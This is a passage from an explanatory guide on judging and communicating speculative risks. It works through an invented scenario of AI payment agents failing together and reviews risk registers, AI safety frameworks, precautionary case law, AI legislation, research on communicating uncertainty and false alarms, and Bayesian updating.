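| Likelihood of the shared fault | 0.03% to 12% over five years; best guess 1%; bands 1 to 4 |
| Basis | Judgements about three steps; no recorded case |
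| Impact | About $20 billion |
| Most useful research | Test whether agents built on one model fail together |
| Owner | Central bank's head of payments |
| Response | Order the manual fallback if agents built on one model approve more than 20% of payments by value for two months in a row |

If the software accepts only one number, the owner can enter the band that contains the mean and put the range in the notes. The mean suits a register meant partly for comparing expected losses. Entering the top band as a precaution would make the danger look well established and divert money from colleagues who enter honest middle estimates for their own risks.

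### Slow risks and unclear ones

The UK government uses its likelihood bands for acute risks, which are sudden events such as fires and attacks. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Its 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. Officials decided that probabilities were less useful for these risks, so they reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how each risk could make others worse.

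The analysis includes instructions for organisations that want to do the same. Staff pick several chronic risks, at random if they have time, and write short scenarios in which these combine. They keep the most challenging scenario and work out its consequences over periods of up to 20 years. Then they decide what to change now, what to adapt later and what to stop doing. This is a good way to find dangers that nobody has thought of, but it does not rank the risks, so a minister who can address only five of the 26 would have to choose them some other way.

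The word "chronic" also combines two different properties, slowness and uncertainty. Job losses from AI may well be slow. A loss of control over an advanced AI system could be sudden, but officials have trouble classifying it because, according to the House of Lords Library, its likelihood and impact are uncertain, though experts have described theoretical pathways to it. The four pages on AI in the chronic analysis discuss bias, fraud, disinformation, unemployment and an arms race, and mention that AI might help someone design a biological weapon, but they do not discuss loss of control.

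The government records that danger elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) explained that the science department keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. This makes a department responsible for the danger, but a hospital or bank that plans from the national register will not find it there. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said of the 2023 register that chronic risks, including extreme ones, needed a thorough assessment over 15 to 25 years. The MP Siân Berry (2026) complained that the government keeps its plans for managing chronic technology risks secret. She accepts that parts may need protection but wants Parliament and the public to see the rest.

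The payments failure fits this system better than loss of control does, because a halt in payments would be an acute event whatever caused it. The chronic analysis already links dependence on digital platforms to an acute risk of technological failure in critical financial infrastructure. The 2026 register adds an entry for "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Officials who own acute risks must also show how chronic risks, including AI, could make them worse. A central bank could therefore describe shared agents as another cause of an outage the register already covers, without having to argue for a new entry for an event that has never happened.

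Organisations outside government can use guidance written for emerging risks. ISO 31050, a 2023 supplement to ISO's general guideline, covers new or changing risks for which people lack data and reliable knowledge. It recommends collecting information continuously, including weak signals, and building up the organisation's ability to recover. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based foundation, published a five-step procedure in 2015 in which an organisation looks for early signs, develops scenarios, chooses a strategy, carries it out and reviews it. Strategies include reducing vulnerability, acting on the factors that contribute to the danger, and deliberately doing nothing for now.

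IRGC also recommends appointing a "conductor" to run the process across departments. This is useful for a danger like the payments failure, for which no single department or company is clearly responsible. Neither document solves the problem of rating likelihood. Both move the danger from the matrix to a watch list until someone knows enough to rate it, and a risk that stays there for years may never get a budget.

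### Where NIST draws the line

The US standards agency NIST covers only risks with existing empirical evidence in its guidance on generative AI. That guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. The restriction has a practical justification, because the framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. A hospital that wants to stop a chatbot inventing patients' symptoms, for example, has little use for advice about systems that do not exist.

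It is not always clear which risks count as speculative. One of the 12 risks on NIST's list is that AI could make it easier to obtain biological or nuclear weapons. NIST describes this risk as "in the future", cites research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine, and acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. The risk is close to speculative, and NIST was right to include it. NIST seems to have accepted a plausible mechanism and some early tests as evidence, even though the tests found little danger.

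By that standard, part of the payments scenario qualifies too. NIST warns about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one model and so become more likely to fail together. A bank's assessor could cite this passage as a reason to test for shared faults, without claiming that NIST endorsed the rest of the scenario.

NIST said in 2024 that later versions of its generative AI guidance might add risks. The agency's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists no successor to that guidance but announces a revision of the general framework on which it is based. In April 2026, NIST also published a plan for separate guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft of the new general framework for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence. The title suggests more interest in future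 systems, but the 2024 guidance is a separate document and its exclusion still applies.

Political decisions, as well as evidence, shape what a standard contains. According to a NIST presentation (March 2026), the US government's AI Action Plan tells the agency to remove references to misinformation and several other topics from the framework, although misinformation made with AI is a documented problem. An assessor should therefore not assume that a danger is small because a standard omits it.

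### What AI companies leave out

Many AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, policies that explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The scores measure the companies' written policies, and their practice may be better or worse. The evaluators' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

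Nine of the companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most do not explain why they left the others out, but Cohere says it excludes AI that acts or copies itself autonomously because studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how harm would occur.

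Cohere's complaint that the research is immature may be fair, but immature research does not show that a danger is small. A company whose models are far behind the most capable ones could reasonably leave such dangers to others, but that is not the reason Cohere gives. A company that always waited for the research to mature would start to prepare only after other people had developed good tests, and those people would often need access to the company's models to do so.

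OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, severe, new and measurable, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Most of these are sensible ways to narrow a long list, but measurability is more doubtful because it favours dangers that researchers already have tests for. Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains which criteria the excluded dangers failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether a danger was left out because it is implausible or because nobody knows how to measure it.

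Google DeepMind tracks all four kinds of danger but treats one, the risk that a model undermines human control, differently. Its framework describes the levels of ability at which this might begin as "exploratory and intended for illustration only", so the company does not say how much of this risk it would accept. This is a reasonable compromise if the company keeps testing for the ability, because it can gather evidence before setting a limit, but until then nobody can accuse it of exceeding one.

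Some companies define the size of the harm they want to prevent. For xAI it is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and for OpenAI it is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company says what probability of such harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues count this as a failure, because in other dangerous industries a limit on risk includes both probability and severity. A company could publish a range with its reasons, as the central bank does for payments, even if any figure it gave for loss of control would be a guess.

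The companies' shared list of dangers also has gaps. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding unlisted kinds of risk. An accidental payments stoppage would probably fall outside most of the frameworks because it involves no weapon, attack, manipulation or AI escaping control, even though it would cost 20 times xAI's threshold.

### The uncertainty paradox in court

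Officials and judges often admit that science cannot settle whether a risk is real, and then demand that science settle it before anyone acts. Dutch researchers Marjolein van Asselt and Ellen Vos call this the uncertainty paradox in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (2006). If scientific advisers report that they don't know, one side will say that they have found no risk, and the other will say that they have failed to show safety.

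Their main example is a case about virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed in small amounts to make livestock grow faster. Danish officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. Doctors would then lose related antibiotics needed for infections that other drugs could not cure. Nobody had shown that virginiamycin had caused this in a patient.

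Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in early 1998, and the European Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for advice. The committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. EU governments banned it anyway that December, together with three other antibiotics. Pfizer sued, arguing that the governments had ignored their own experts and acted on a risk nobody had demonstrated.

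The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. It ruled that governments did not have to wait for conclusive proof or for people to fall ill, but could not base a ban on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody had checked scientifically. The danger had to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

The evidence that met this test mostly concerned the mechanism. Scientists knew that feeding antibiotics to animals produced resistant bacteria, and they had found bacteria resistant to this family of drugs in animals and people. In a recent Danish experiment, resistance had passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. Several international and national bodies had recommended that farmers stop using growth promoters related to human medicines. The scientific committee had seen the rat experiment and thought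 it showed too little about real conditions. The court let the governments disagree with the committee, provided they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. It accepted that they had done so by using other reports and parts of the committee's own analysis.

Van Asselt and Vos object that the court recognised the uncertainty but still relied on science to settle whether the risk was real enough. The experts could not, so the judges ended up examining a scientific dispute themselves. Another criticism is that nobody can say in advance when a risk stops being "purely hypothetical" and becomes "adequately backed up". Pfizer could point to a committee of experts that found the evidence insufficient, the governments could point to other experts, and the judgment gives future regulators no standard for choosing between them.

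These criticisms are fair, but the test is still useful for speculative risks. It is a legal version of the complaint against mere possibility arguments, and a regulator can meet it without a single recorded case of the harm. A regulator that banned payments agents today based on the invented scenario would probably fail the test. If researchers gave agents at five test banks the same faulty data and all of them began rejecting one another's transfers, the regulator would have evidence comparable to the rat experiment. It would still have to show that a ban was proportionate, and a cheap manual fallback would count against the ban.

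The test also tends to make new dangers look hypothetical, because it depends on the data available at the time, and people have usually done more research on an old antibiotic than on a new technology. A company can prolong this by keeping outsiders away from its systems. Judges could reduce the incentive to do so by asking who had the means to investigate. Like the proposals for handling the collider lawsuits, this would let them examine how people reached a conclusion without deciding the science.

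### Genetically modified crops

The same paradox affected the EU's decisions on genetically modified crops for years. A company that wants to sell such a crop applies for approval, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses it, and national governments vote on the result. The law explicitly allows for uncertainty by referring to the precautionary principle and requiring companies to monitor approved crops for unanticipated effects.

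In their 2008 study of this system, van Asselt and Vos argued that the decisions still relied on science to provide certainty. Governments that opposed a crop pointed to gaps in knowledge, such as its long-term effects on wildlife, while supporters cited EFSA's conclusion that the crop was unlikely to cause harm. Objections about missing knowledge were met with demands for evidence of damage. When governments could not agree, the Commission usually approved the crop based on EFSA's opinion.

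The Austrian region of Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops in 2003. EU law allowed an exception only if the region had new scientific evidence about a problem specific to it. The European Food Safety Authority found none, the Commission refused permission, and the EU's courts upheld the refusal. The rule made sense as a way to stop regions from disguising trade barriers as safety measures, but it did not allow a ban on the grounds that too little was known about the crops.

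Since 2015, EU governments have been able to stop farmers growing an approved genetically modified crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on local agriculture. More than half of them soon did. Politicians who disliked the crops no longer had to present their objections as scientific findings or leave scientists at the European Food Safety Authority to answer questions about farming policy. The change settled the political dispute better than the scientific one, because it also made it easier to restrict a crop without any evidence of danger.

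### When AI law counts a danger that has not happened

Lawmakers who regulate the most capable AI models have partly avoided the paradox. The main duties they impose depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, which is easier to establish than whether the model is dangerous. Definitions of danger then determine what the developer has to look for.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

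New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed the prohibition and aligned the definition with California's.

The EU's AI Act has no damage threshold. It applies to systemic risks, which come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable". Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them always to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look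 for others. The code refers to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully, and developers should also consider where research and adoption are heading.

| Law | What makes a danger count | Damage threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Foreseeable and material, through one of the listed routes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
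| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Reasonably foreseeable, specific to advanced capabilities and able to spread widely | None | Assess and reduce the risk; give the EU's AI Office a safety framework; report serious incidents |

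None of these laws requires that the harm has already happened, and none states a minimum probability. Their reach therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "foreseeable". Lawyers usually take it to mean what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected, so a company cannot avoid the law simply by refusing to look for dangers. Published scenarios and experiments make a danger harder to dismiss as unforeseeable, which gives outside researchers some influence over what the law covers. They also give company lawyers one more reason to discourage staff from writing down hazards.

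The American laws mostly require developers to explain what they will do and then do it. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to "consider" a pause in development is much harder to fine than one that promises to pause. The law may therefore encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, unless regulators or customers insist on firmer language.

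The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The Commission can demand safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can order a model off the market. "Substantiated" is imprecise in much the same way as "adequately backed up" was in the Pfizer case. If a developer challenges such an order, judges may have to decide how much experimental evidence is enough to justify acting on the risk of a disaster that has never occurred.

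The payments failure would cost 20 times California's threshold, but under SB 53's definitions the model's developer would not have to mention the danger in its framework. A faulty update that makes agents reject transfers is not a weapon, an escape from control or a crime, and lost trade may not be property damage. If the agents instead took the money without meaningful human oversight, the developer might have to include the danger.

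The EU's definition seems to fit better, since a fault in one model would spread to every bank that used it. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of advanced models, and a developer could reply that ordinary software from a shared supplier poses the same danger. The central bank would then have to rely on the narrower argument that agents choose their own steps.

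The danger from AI agents may fit more easily into banking law. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to test their systems, plan for outages and examine whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier. These duties apply whether or not the supplier sells AI, so a supervisor does not have to prove that AI agents are dangerous before asking a bank how it would make payments without them.

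## Talking about the danger with colleagues and the public

A banking supervisor can ask a bank how it would make payments without AI agents, but eventually someone will ask her why she wants to know. If she answers that agents at several banks might fail together, some listeners will think she is predicting a disaster, and others will think it sounds like science fiction.

### Why these conversations go wrong

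People use the words "speculative" and "hypothetical" to dismiss dangers as well as to describe them, which can make the dangers harder to discuss. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives examples from 2023. An editorial in *Nature* contrasted talk of existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity) with "actual risks", and a week later the *Washington Post* called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". The EU court in the Pfizer case used nearly the same phrase, but it looked at the evidence before deciding whether the phrase applied. Someone who is told that a danger is hypothetical can ask whether the speaker means that it is unlikely, unproven or badly described.

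Speakers also worry about their reputations. Critics quoted in the *Post* said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research", and few engineers want colleagues to say that about them. Suppose an employee persuades her bank to pay for a backup against a payment failure that has a 1% chance of happening. There is a 99% chance that the failure won't happen and she will look foolish. If she says nothing and the failure happens, she can say that nobody else predicted it either. A manager can make speaking up easier by asking everyone on the team for a written estimate, so that nobody has to volunteer a warning and risk seeming alarmist.

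Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. One warned that a scenario can be easy to talk about without being the greatest risk. The payments failure, in which software rejects bank transfers, is harder to talk about because it has no villain and little drama, so people may give it less thought than it deserves.

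### Warnings from people with something to gain

When an AI company warns about AI, listeners may suspect it of advertising how powerful its products are, or of seeking rules that favor it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the second accusation. It argues that the largest companies escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, but it documents no case of this.

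*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, tests such accusations premise by premise. One is that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried. It partly agrees with the critics about regulation, because executives who resist laws while promoting self-regulation could well draw attention away from present harms. But it finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep public attention on the distant future.

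If people have a motive for making a claim, that is a reason for someone else to check it, as with the physicists at CERN. Reassurances can be just as self-interested as warnings. For example, a bank that has spent heavily on payments agents would like them to be safe.

When judging a warning, it helps to ask what the speaker loses by giving it and who would gain from the proposed remedy. For example, a supplier of AI models might warn that payments agents could fail together. If it proposes a licence that only large suppliers can afford, the regulator should look for evidence from other sources before acting. If it shows banks its test results and advises them to buy from its competitors as well, the warning deserves more weight because the supplier is giving up sales. The regulator should still be careful, because a company can propose a strict measure to look public-spirited, knowing that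 no government will adopt it.

### Whether future dangers distract from present harms

Nordmann's complaint that ethical concern is scarce has a close relative in AI policy, the claim that talk of future dangers distracts people from harms that are already happening. El Louadi puts the claim in a current form by sorting AI risks into two levels:

| Level | Risk | Evidence | Tractability | Current impact |
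|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, observable | Job losses | Documented | High | More than 300 million jobs at risk |
| 1, observable | Amplified bias | Measured | Medium | Worse information in 95% of generative AI deployments |
| 1, observable | Concentrated power | Quantified | Low | Four companies control 90% of computing power |
| 2, speculative | A superintelligent AI with harmful goals | Hypothetical | Near zero | None observed |
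| 2, speculative | AI that repeatedly improves itself | Unobserved | Currently intractable | None observed |

He concludes that governments should deal with the first level now. In his view, the second level diverts money and policy attention, and encourages the public to accept present harms in order to avoid a future catastrophe.

Sorting risks by evidence is useful, but it does not show which ones deserve the most effort. Part of the top row has not been observed either, because jobs "at risk" are a forecast. El Louadi treats being hard to deal with as a reason to put speculative risks aside, yet he wants immediate action on concentrated power, which he also rates as hard to deal with. His evidence ends in 2025, and the entries marked as unobserved need rechecking as AI companies use their own models for more of their research. Most importantly, he gives no figures for the money or attention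 he thinks has been diverted.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives distract the public. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

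The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. Study 3 was the largest and repeated the measures from the first two.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
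| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger study. In Study 3, every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

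This is good evidence against the idea that reading about one danger makes people forget another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the rationalist forum LessWrong, goes further and says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments cannot show the effect of years of coverage. The main test also used separate ratings, so participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, as a finance minister with a fixed budget must.

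### Budgets, newspapers and legislators

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

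The evidence on institutions is thin and indirect. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarmist coverage of AI in British headlines often matched existential themes, but counting what newspapers printed does not show what they left out. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work showing that policy documents mix dramatic stories about AI with accounts of specific uses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The UK's analysis of chronic risks leaves out loss of control, which also fits poorly with the claim that future dangers have displaced attention to present ones.

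None of this shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would track grants, parliamentary questions and news stories before and after warnings such as the May 2023 statement, in which leading AI scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It would have to measure amounts as well as shares. If a government raised its spending on AI risks from $10 million to $30 million, and spending on present harms rose from $8 million to $12 million, the share spent on present harms would fall from 80% to 40% despite the $4 million increase.

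In a small office, some distraction is almost certain, because every inspector who moves to payments agents stops working on card fraud.

Campaigners have a different reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about unemployment and damage to mental health raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. The study aimed to mobilise the public, so its results are a guide to which messages work, not which dangers are largest. For the payments failure, the results suggest talking about wages that do not arrive and shops that cannot take cards.

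### Stating uncertainty without losing trust

Experts often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that tested this. In the first, some participants read that an official report had estimated UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Similar texts covered tigers in India and global warming.

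On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the numbers slightly and left trust in their source almost unchanged, while the sentence lowered both more. The results were much the same for immigration figures, whatever people already thought about immigration. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of a real article trusted the unemployment rate about equally with and without a range.

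In the third experiment, adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty. Giving a range lowered trust when the range replaced the best estimate, but not when the two appeared together. A central bank should therefore say that the chance of a payments failure is about 1%, with a range from 0.03% to 12%, instead of giving the range alone.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They then showed 2,309 British people either current deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast's best estimate was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Showing a range did not reduce trust, even for the forecast. But people who saw a range rated the number as no more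 uncertain than people who did not, so some may have kept their trust because they had not taken in the uncertainty.

Other studies are less encouraging. Kerr and colleagues mention one in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025), a margin of error made information about a health precaution seem less trustworthy to Norwegians, while the effect on Americans was smaller and not statistically significant. It also made people less willing to take the precaution. That makes persuasion harder, but people who learn that a benefit is uncertain have a sensible reason to be less keen on the precaution.

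A speculative risk is harder to explain than any of these figures, because its range comes from judgement and may leave out whole routes to the harm. Stanford News (2019) describes a study of global warming forecasts that comes closer to this problem. Americans trusted scientists more when the forecast included both a best and a worst case for sea-level rise. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the full consequences. An honest speaker may have to make the same admission about payments agents and accept losing some trust.

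*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews work on other kinds of uncertainty. Audiences generally react badly to disagreement among experts, and some studies suggest that they prefer narrow ranges to wide ones, so they might react badly to a range as wide as the central bank's. In a Canadian experiment about an invented microorganism in tap water, people trusted the government slightly more when it called the problem a potential risk and recommended precautions. Speakers may therefore find it easier to admit doubt if they also propose something to do.

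Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a government representative announced a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness either with certainty or as a range with an explanation. When participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced, those who had heard the certain version lost more trust. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when officials admit uncertainty repeatedly, as they would have to for a danger that stays unresolved for years.

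### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

Many officials worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings. Most of the research on this is about weather, and tornadoes are a good test because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Studies of tornado false alarms conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that a county's false-alarm rate predicted whether residents took shelter, but did not predict how many false alarms they thought there had been. If people hadn't noticed the false alarms, something else about those counties might explain their behaviour. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed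 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's rate and protective action. But almost all the counties had very high rates, averaging about 87%, so there was little variation in which to detect an effect.

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports one in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice moderately less often when 38 of the 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than in a version with nine fewer false alarms.

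Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave British participants a forecast in each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection. For some participants, nearly half the seasons were designed to bring a false alarm, compared with 14% for those given accurate forecasts. The false alarms reduced what people paid after later warnings. But people still paid more when the forecast probability was higher, and that probability affected payments much more than past errors did.

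Giving a probability also helped in a game that Bolton and Katok ran with students in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018). In each of 100 rounds, a player could pay a fixed cost or risk a larger loss. Recommendations without probabilities worked well when they matched what players would have done anyway. Probabilities were better at persuading players to depart from their usual choice, partly because false alarms did more damage to recommendations given alone. Forecasts that combined the two kept most of the advantages of both. A central bank that wants banks to do something unusual, such as building a manual fallback, should therefore give its probability estimate along with its advice.

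Everyone can find out by the evening whether a forecast tornado came, but a speculative warning about payments agents covers five years. If the chance of failure really is 1%, five uneventful years do not show that the warning was wrong. If an official gives ten unrelated warnings, each of a 1% chance of disaster, there is about a 90% chance that none of the disasters will happen. If she said each time that disaster was coming, listeners may reasonably conclude that she exaggerates. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, which can reduce scepticism. For the payments failure, that would mean publishing the 1% at the start and explaining afterwards whether the evidence had changed.

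### Describing a danger without helping to cause it

Accurate information about a danger can help someone cause it, which is called an information hazard. A report that explains exactly how to make payments agents fail would help banks fix them, but it would also help criminals attack them. If the central bank keeps the whole report secret, however, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes, and the public has to trust the bank about both the danger and the cost of the remedy.

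An author can start by asking how much the description would add to what an attacker already knows, and whether defenders could use it in time. Publishing is easier to justify when the method is widely known or when a fix is ready. It is harder to justify when the detail is new and the weakness will take years to repair. The usual compromises all give something up:

| Compromise | Main cost |
|---|---|
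| Publish the kind of danger and its consequences, but leave out the method | Readers cannot check whether the method would work |
| Tell those who can fix the weakness first, and publish after a deadline | The owner may stall, or the information may leak before the fix is ready |
| Show the full evidence only to approved reviewers | Whoever chooses the reviewers can choose friendly ones, and fewer people look for errors |
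| Publish test results without the test materials | Other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly |

For the payments failure, the central bank could tell the public that agents built on the same model share faults, how many banks use that model, and how long a recovery would take. It could share the data that triggers the fault only with the banks, the supplier and an independent laboratory. The public could then debate the fallback without learning how to repeat the experiment.

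Secrecy can protect a weak argument from criticism. Someone who says that the evidence is too dangerous to show may be right, but listeners cannot tell. They can ask who else has seen it, whether any of those people had a reason to disagree, and when it will become public. If nobody outside the speaker's organisation has checked the evidence, the warning should carry less weight, and the first step should be an independent review.

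### Two statements rewritten

These invented statements about the payments example would start an argument that nobody could settle. The first is alarming:

> AI agents are going to bring down the banks, and the people in charge are asleep.

The speaker could instead say:

> If the main banks run payments on agents built on one model, a fault could spread between them and stop the country's payments for several days. This has never happened, but I think it could because a few models already underlie many financial products, and even separately built models may share weaknesses. I put the chance at about 3% over five years, with a range of 0.5% to 12%. I would lower my estimate to below 0.5% if agents at five test banks, given the same faulty data, rarely made the same mistake. I want the central bank to order the $50 million manual fallback now.

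The second is dismissive:

> This is science fiction, and banks have real problems to deal with.

A more useful version would be:

> Payments would stop for days only if a fault spread between banks and the safeguards were too slow. I doubt that a fault would spread, because each bank gives its agents different data and limits. Past outages had other causes, but nobody has tested whether a fault would spread this way. I put the chance of payments stopping for days at about 0.2% over five years, with a range from 0.03% to 1%. I would raise my estimate above 0.5% if agents at five test banks, given the same faulty data, usually made the same mistake. I don't want to buy the fallback yet. Banks should report how many payments their agents approve, and keep their old software until someone has run that test.

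The two estimates differ by a factor of 15, but the speakers could agree about most of the scenario. Both could accept a 50% chance that agents come to control payments at the main banks and a 20% chance that safeguards act too slowly to contain a spreading fault. They would then disagree only about the step in between, the chance that a fault can spread, which the first speaker would put at 30% and the second at 2%. Their proposals follow from their estimates, because the fallback would save $300 million on average if the risk is 3%, but only $20 million if it is 0.2%.

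Both have also said that the same experiment would change their minds. Before anyone runs it, the two should agree on what frequencies count as "rarely" and "usually", or each may claim the result proves them right.

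## Revising the judgement as evidence arrives

Two people who agree that an experiment would change their minds still have to work out by how much. The same question comes up after every incident, test result and uneventful year. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

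### Updating the payments estimate

The central bank's 1% for the invented payments failure includes a 10% belief that a failure can spread between banks, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that one morning a faulty update makes one bank's agents reject good transfers. Agents at a second bank start doing the same, and staff shut both down within twenty minutes. The two banks might have had separate faults by coincidence, but the analysts judge this near miss six times likelier if failures can spread than if they can't. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. With the other two steps unchanged, the five-year chance of a national stoppage becomes

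*0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2* = 4%.

Suppose instead that the banks have an uneventful year. The analysts think that if failures can spread, there is a 10% chance each year of seeing some sign of it, and that otherwise there will be no sign. The probability of a quiet year is then 0.9 if failures can spread and 1 if they can't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 and their belief that failures can spread falls only to about 9%.

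Each row of the table starts again from the 10% belief.

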